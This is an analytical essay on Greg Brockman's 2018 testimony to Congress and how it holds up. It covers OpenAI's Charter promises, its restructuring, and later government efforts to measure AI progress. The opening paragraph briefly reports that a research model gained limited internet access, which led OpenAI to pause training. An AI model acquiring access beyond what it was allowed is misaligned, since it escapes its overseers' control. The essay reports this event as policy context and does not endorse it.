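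OpenAI's November 2026 report *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and reviews that a model must go through before staff can use it and before release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI dated 16 November, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

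The pause suggests that the pledge has some influence on what OpenAI does, because even 11 days is a significant delay for a company with close rivals. But the pause came too late to meet Brockman's promise of steps "well in advance" of AGI, which by his own reckoning had arrived with Astra more than two weeks earlier.

### Help for a rival that is ahead

The Charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Brockman repeated the promise to Congress but left out the condition that would typically trigger it, that the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter's text is in AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents.

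OpenAI has kept competing. In April 2026 Brockman expected AGI within a couple of years, and if he was right, any rival of similar strength would probably have met the time condition. An obvious candidate is Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-focused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote OpenAI's account of the boat race before leaving OpenAI. But under the clause OpenAI judges whether a rival is value-aligned, and it can always answer that it is ahead of that rival.

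The Charter's standing is now unclear. It was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Euronews (2026) found no mention of stepping aside in the five new principles the company had published that April. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named these five principles as the guide to its work. One of them is adaptability. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects to update its positions as it learns more and promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change. OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise to help a rival, but it has stopped drawing attention to it.

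Brockman's view also seems to have changed. In 2018 he wrote that AGI projects needed to be able to come together "under one roof" before building such a powerful system. On 30 November 2026 he and Altman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. It also proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. There is a decent case for the newer view, since a merger of the leading laboratories would put enormous power in one place, which the Charter also opposes. But having several competitors is safe only if they all follow common rules, whereas OpenAI could have honoured the 2018 promise alone.

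### A hundred Microsofts

In his last pledge, Brockman wrote that if AGI could produce the value of "100 Microsofts or more", returns beyond some point should not belong exclusively to a small group, because the rest of humanity would have shared the risks. Microsoft was worth roughly $750 billion at the time, so 100 Microsofts would have been worth about $75 trillion, not far below the world's yearly economic output.

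In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it reorganised to take in investors and capped their returns at 100 times what they put in. The cap was generous, but it gave "some point" a specific value. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it restructured under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Microsoft, which had invested $13.8 billion, held 27% of the stock after the restructuring, according to Fortune (2026).

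The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and owns shares in it, so part of the gains can go to charitable work. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh social good alongside profit. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, objects that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, where they have investors to satisfy. The agreement required the Foundation to add one director who was not on the company's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led the work on human preferences that Brockman recommended to Dunn.

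Critics have also noticed changes to the wording of OpenAI's mission in its tax filings. The programmer Simon Willison compared the filings year by year and found that OpenAI added the word "safely" in 2022 and removed it in the filing for 2024. OpenAI had said when it announced its restructuring that the words had changed "to serve the same goal", in a statement quoted by Fortune. The missing word is weak evidence that OpenAI's priorities have changed, because the new mission is the one Brockman read out to Congress in 2018, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which didn't mention safety either. Removing the cap on investors' returns matters much more, because investors can now keep returns that would once have gone to the nonprofit.

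## The request that governments measure AI progress

Brockman's written statement ends with two recommendations for governments. The first is that they should put more resources into measuring where the AI field was, how quickly progress was accelerating and what roadblocks lay ahead. The second is that they should start laying foundations for international coordination, because AGI's effects, like the internet's, would cross borders.

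Brockman reasoned that if several governments set up teams to measure AI, the teams would have a strong motive to talk to their foreign counterparts and agree on common methods, and could then develop global standards. He called this the most practical place to start.

Brockman told the members that measurement would move policy "towards forecasts rather than intuition". The claim that AGI was "decades away" is an intuition, because nobody who made it at the hearing said what evidence would change their mind. A forecast based on data gives a rate and a date, which people can check against what happens. His own forecast for compute failed badly, but it was specific enough that people could see it failing and correct it.

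Brockman also disagreed with other established voices in the field who, he wrote, had tried to calm people by saying that AGI was nothing to worry about or unfathomably far off. He recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution". He had used measurement to make nearly the opposite point in *Statement of Greg Brockman*, his 2016 testimony to a Senate subcommittee. There he said that objective measures help people tell real progress from hype, and that advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades". Measurement is useful whether people overestimate or underestimate progress, which counts in the request's favour.

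### What he wanted agencies to do

Brockman answered most policy questions at the hearing by suggesting that governments measure AI progress. He did so when Barbara Comstock asked how industry could work with government, when Daniel Lipinski asked about lost jobs and when Randy Weber asked about retraining. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, wondered whether Congress needed a new agency for AI, and asked Brockman if he had a model of what a measure of progress would look like.

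Brockman said existing agencies could measure AI progress. He named the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards, and DIUx, a Pentagon office that worked with technology companies. In the exchange, printed by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, he suggested standard environments in which academics and companies could test robots, and competitions on problems that agencies wanted solved. DIUx had already released a set of satellite images and used it in a public competition. The agencies would get useful tools, learn about the field and build ties with companies.

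This only partly answers McNerney's question. A competition measures how well the best entrant does on one problem, but Brockman had said that governments needed to know which capabilities were likely to arrive and when. The compute study, which he offered Comstock as an example, came closer to providing that. He had been clearer in 2016, when he asked for competitions and, separately, for the government to monitor the whole field, forecast its progress and predict when important applications would appear.

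Competitions also tend to speed up progress on whatever they measure. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for self-driving cars in the Mojave Desert, and the best car managed about seven miles. Eighteen months later five teams finished a 132-mile course. Brockman counted this effect as an advantage, which is somewhat at odds with his warning about an AI race. A competition in making AI systems safer would avoid the problem, but he didn't propose one to McNerney.

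Bill Foster thought Congress itself lacked the technical capacity to deal with issues like AI, and he blamed cuts to the number and pay of congressional staff. When he asked whether any of the witnesses thought Congress had enough capacity, Weber, who was chairing by then, joked, "I can answer that." Foster wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on technical questions until it lost its funding in the 1990s. He praised GAO for bringing in good experts, but said Congress needed more "bandwidth" than that.

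Foster's plan competed with Brockman's for money and attention, but it would have fixed a different problem. It would have given lawmakers people who could quickly explain what the data produced by Brockman's plan meant.

### OpenAI's other witness

OpenAI had already suggested both ten weeks before Brockman testified, when Jack Clark, its strategy and communications director, appeared before a different House subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) proposed making one agency, perhaps NIST, the "pre-eminent measurer of AI", and asked whether it might be worth reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995. He also wanted competitions on the safety and predictability of AI systems.

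Clark was more specific than Brockman about what was missing. He helped produce the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks AI progress, and had found that some basic data did not exist. Companies kept the performance of their self-driving cars secret, and researchers had no standard environments for testing robots. There was little information on where governments and companies were using AI, and little coordinated evaluation of whether it was ready for fields such as health care. Clark also gave a better reason than Brockman did for governments to measure progress themselves. He argued that learning about a subject directly is more reliable than listening to witnesses, however well-meaning.

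Exactly a year after Brockman's appearance, Clark testified to the full Science Committee. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he asked for "a publicly funded weather forecasting service" for AI. He wanted the government to keep testing AI systems on the market for harmful failures, and suggested that NIST develop tests for bias. He also wanted more money for NIST and more openness about the AI that federal agencies buy. He said companies were cautious about talking to a government without enough technical staff, because officials might misunderstand them and make bad policy. In a footnote, he explained that he could be blunt because OpenAI sold no commercial products, so regulation could not hurt its business.

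### Whether anyone listened

It's hard to show that Brockman's testimony changed anything. Comstock had already announced a bill telling NIST to support AI development when Brockman spoke, and he said he was encouraged to hear of it. The clearest sign that OpenAI's ideas were circulating came in September 2018, when Will Hurd and Robin Kelly, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the subcommittee that had heard Clark, published *Rise of the Machines*. They saw NIST as a key player in setting standards, described the AI Index's data as critical and backed DARPA-style competitions. They listed the June hearing in a footnote but did not name Brockman. They had also heard from many other witnesses, so even Clark's influence is uncertain.

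Brockman wanted to measure how fast the field was moving so that governments could prepare, while Hurd and Kelly wanted to measure the safety and security of AI products. They wrote that an agreed standard for doing so should, at a minimum, "precede any new regulations". That condition gives companies that dislike regulation a reason to keep disagreeing about the standard.

### What governments built

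Governments later built much of what Brockman asked for, though mostly after 2022, when ChatGPT made AI a political issue. The main steps are below, along with the AI Index, which is a university project.

| Body or agreement | Date | What it does | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | First report 2017 | Publishes yearly data on AI | None |
| GAO's science and technology team | January 2019 | Assesses technologies for Congress | None |
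| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Advises organisations on measuring and managing AI risks | None; use is voluntary |
| UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Tests advanced models | None; relies on companies to give access |
| US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Announced November 2023 | Tests advanced models, from within NIST | None; relies on companies to give access |
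| International network of such institutes | First met November 2024 | Compares and develops testing methods | None |
| US early-access framework | June 2026 | Seeks government access to leading models up to 30 days before release | None in the framework itself |
| US–China AI dialogue | Announced September 2026 | Talks, and a channel for AI incidents | None |

Brockman was largely right that the United States could use its existing agencies. GAO's new team also did part of what Foster wanted from the Office of Technology Assessment. NIST's framework followed from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which came out of the same House committee. At a committee hearing in June 2023, covered in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, NIST's framework and its "precision measurement expertise" were cited as drivers of progress in AI.

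His reasoning about international coordination held up among friendly countries. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. The wider network began with ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya, and in December 2025 it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its measurement teams talk to each other and work towards common methods, which is close to what he described.

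China was not among the members, although Brockman had warned that a more adversarial climate would make a good outcome less likely. In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to the dialogue after a summit between their leaders. Technical teams may want to compare results, but they need permission from their governments, and a government that sees AI as a contest has reasons to keep its measurements secret. At the 2018 hearing, Debbie Lesko, an Arizona Republican, already wanted to know where the United States ranked.

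### Who measures now

Much of the best public measurement now comes from private nonprofits. Epoch AI publishes the training compute figures that show how Brockman's forecast turned out. METR, which tests how well AI systems can work on their own, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Brockman wanted this kind of forecast, with a rate that later tests can check, but he had asked governments to produce it.

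Governments can see things that these groups cannot, but they don't necessarily publish what they learn. In November 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information on its early-access framework. Secrecy is sometimes justified, for example when a test shows how a model could help someone build a weapon. But it still leaves Congress and the public relying on intuition, even if officials are well informed.

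Anyone measuring AI progress also has to keep building harder tests, because a test can no longer show improvement once systems get nearly every answer right. ImageNet's creators designed its image competition in 2010 to be too hard for existing systems, but within seven years the best ones had almost mastered it. Brockman raised a related problem in 2016, when he warned that fixed datasets are a poor way to measure systems that act in the world and change their surroundings. The title of METR's November report describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". If a government takes years to agree on a standard, the leading models could easily have surpassed it by then.

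Missing information is probably the bigger obstacle. Clark's comparison with weather forecasting fails here, because measuring AI progress depends on what developers disclose. OpenAI could estimate the compute behind well-known AI results in 2018 largely because researchers published so much about their work. Brockman told Lesko that the field's ethos was to publish, but that some things might become too powerful to share, and that this was "kind of up to each company". The study that Brockman offered Congress as a model would be much harder to repeat today, partly because OpenAI has not disclosed the compute used for GPT-6 Astra.

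Independent researchers have trouble measuring AI progress themselves. Brockman told Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, that OpenAI's Dota work had needed about 10,000 machines, and that he didn't see how academics could get access to that many.

### Was it enough?

The government had good reason to measure AI progress before regulating it. In 2018 few people knew which kind of AI would matter, and the members heard far more about a video game than about the language model that led to ChatGPT. Detailed rules written that year would probably have targeted the wrong systems. Measurement was cheap, did not require anyone to accept a particular view of AGI, and would have given the government some staff who understood AI before it had to make decisions about it.

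But a measurement only helps if someone can act on it. The early-access framework was voluntary, and the executive order behind it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Access to the models alone would not have let the government force the withdrawal. Brockman had proposed no such power, and no rule for what a government should do if its measurements showed that AGI was close.

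In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models, which went well beyond Brockman's advice to McNerney. Two years later, Altman and other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift in posture. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, reported that by October 2026 OpenAI's executives were again calling for federal safety rules.

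Brockman's position is unclear. He and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. The group backs candidates who want federal law to override state AI laws. OpenAI meanwhile had a strategy of working through the states, which its chief strategist called "reverse federalism" (Stan 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). OpenAI says the donation was personal. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and he later told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Someone can consistently support a national law while opposing 50 different state laws, but a $25 million donation is stronger evidence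 of a person's priorities than a social media post. Charlie Blaettler, who works for a group formed to counter Leading the Future, told Rozen that some industry leaders only "pay lip service to regulation".

On 29 September 2026, Brockman signed an accord with President Trump on OpenAI's behalf, alongside the leaders of five other companies. The accord is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, work with an independent outside auditor and have a committee of its board review the findings. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety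 agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that, for now, the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

The accord goes further than the 2018 request by bringing auditors inside the companies, where the important information now is. But it leaves the companies to organise the checking, whereas Brockman wanted governments to do the measuring. In hindsight, his request was too small, mainly because he didn't ask that companies be required to give governments the information needed to measure AI. A basic rule requiring laboratories to report the size of their largest training runs and the results of safety tests would have been a small burden in 2018, when they published most of their research anyway. Such a rule would be far more useful now, because they no longer do so.
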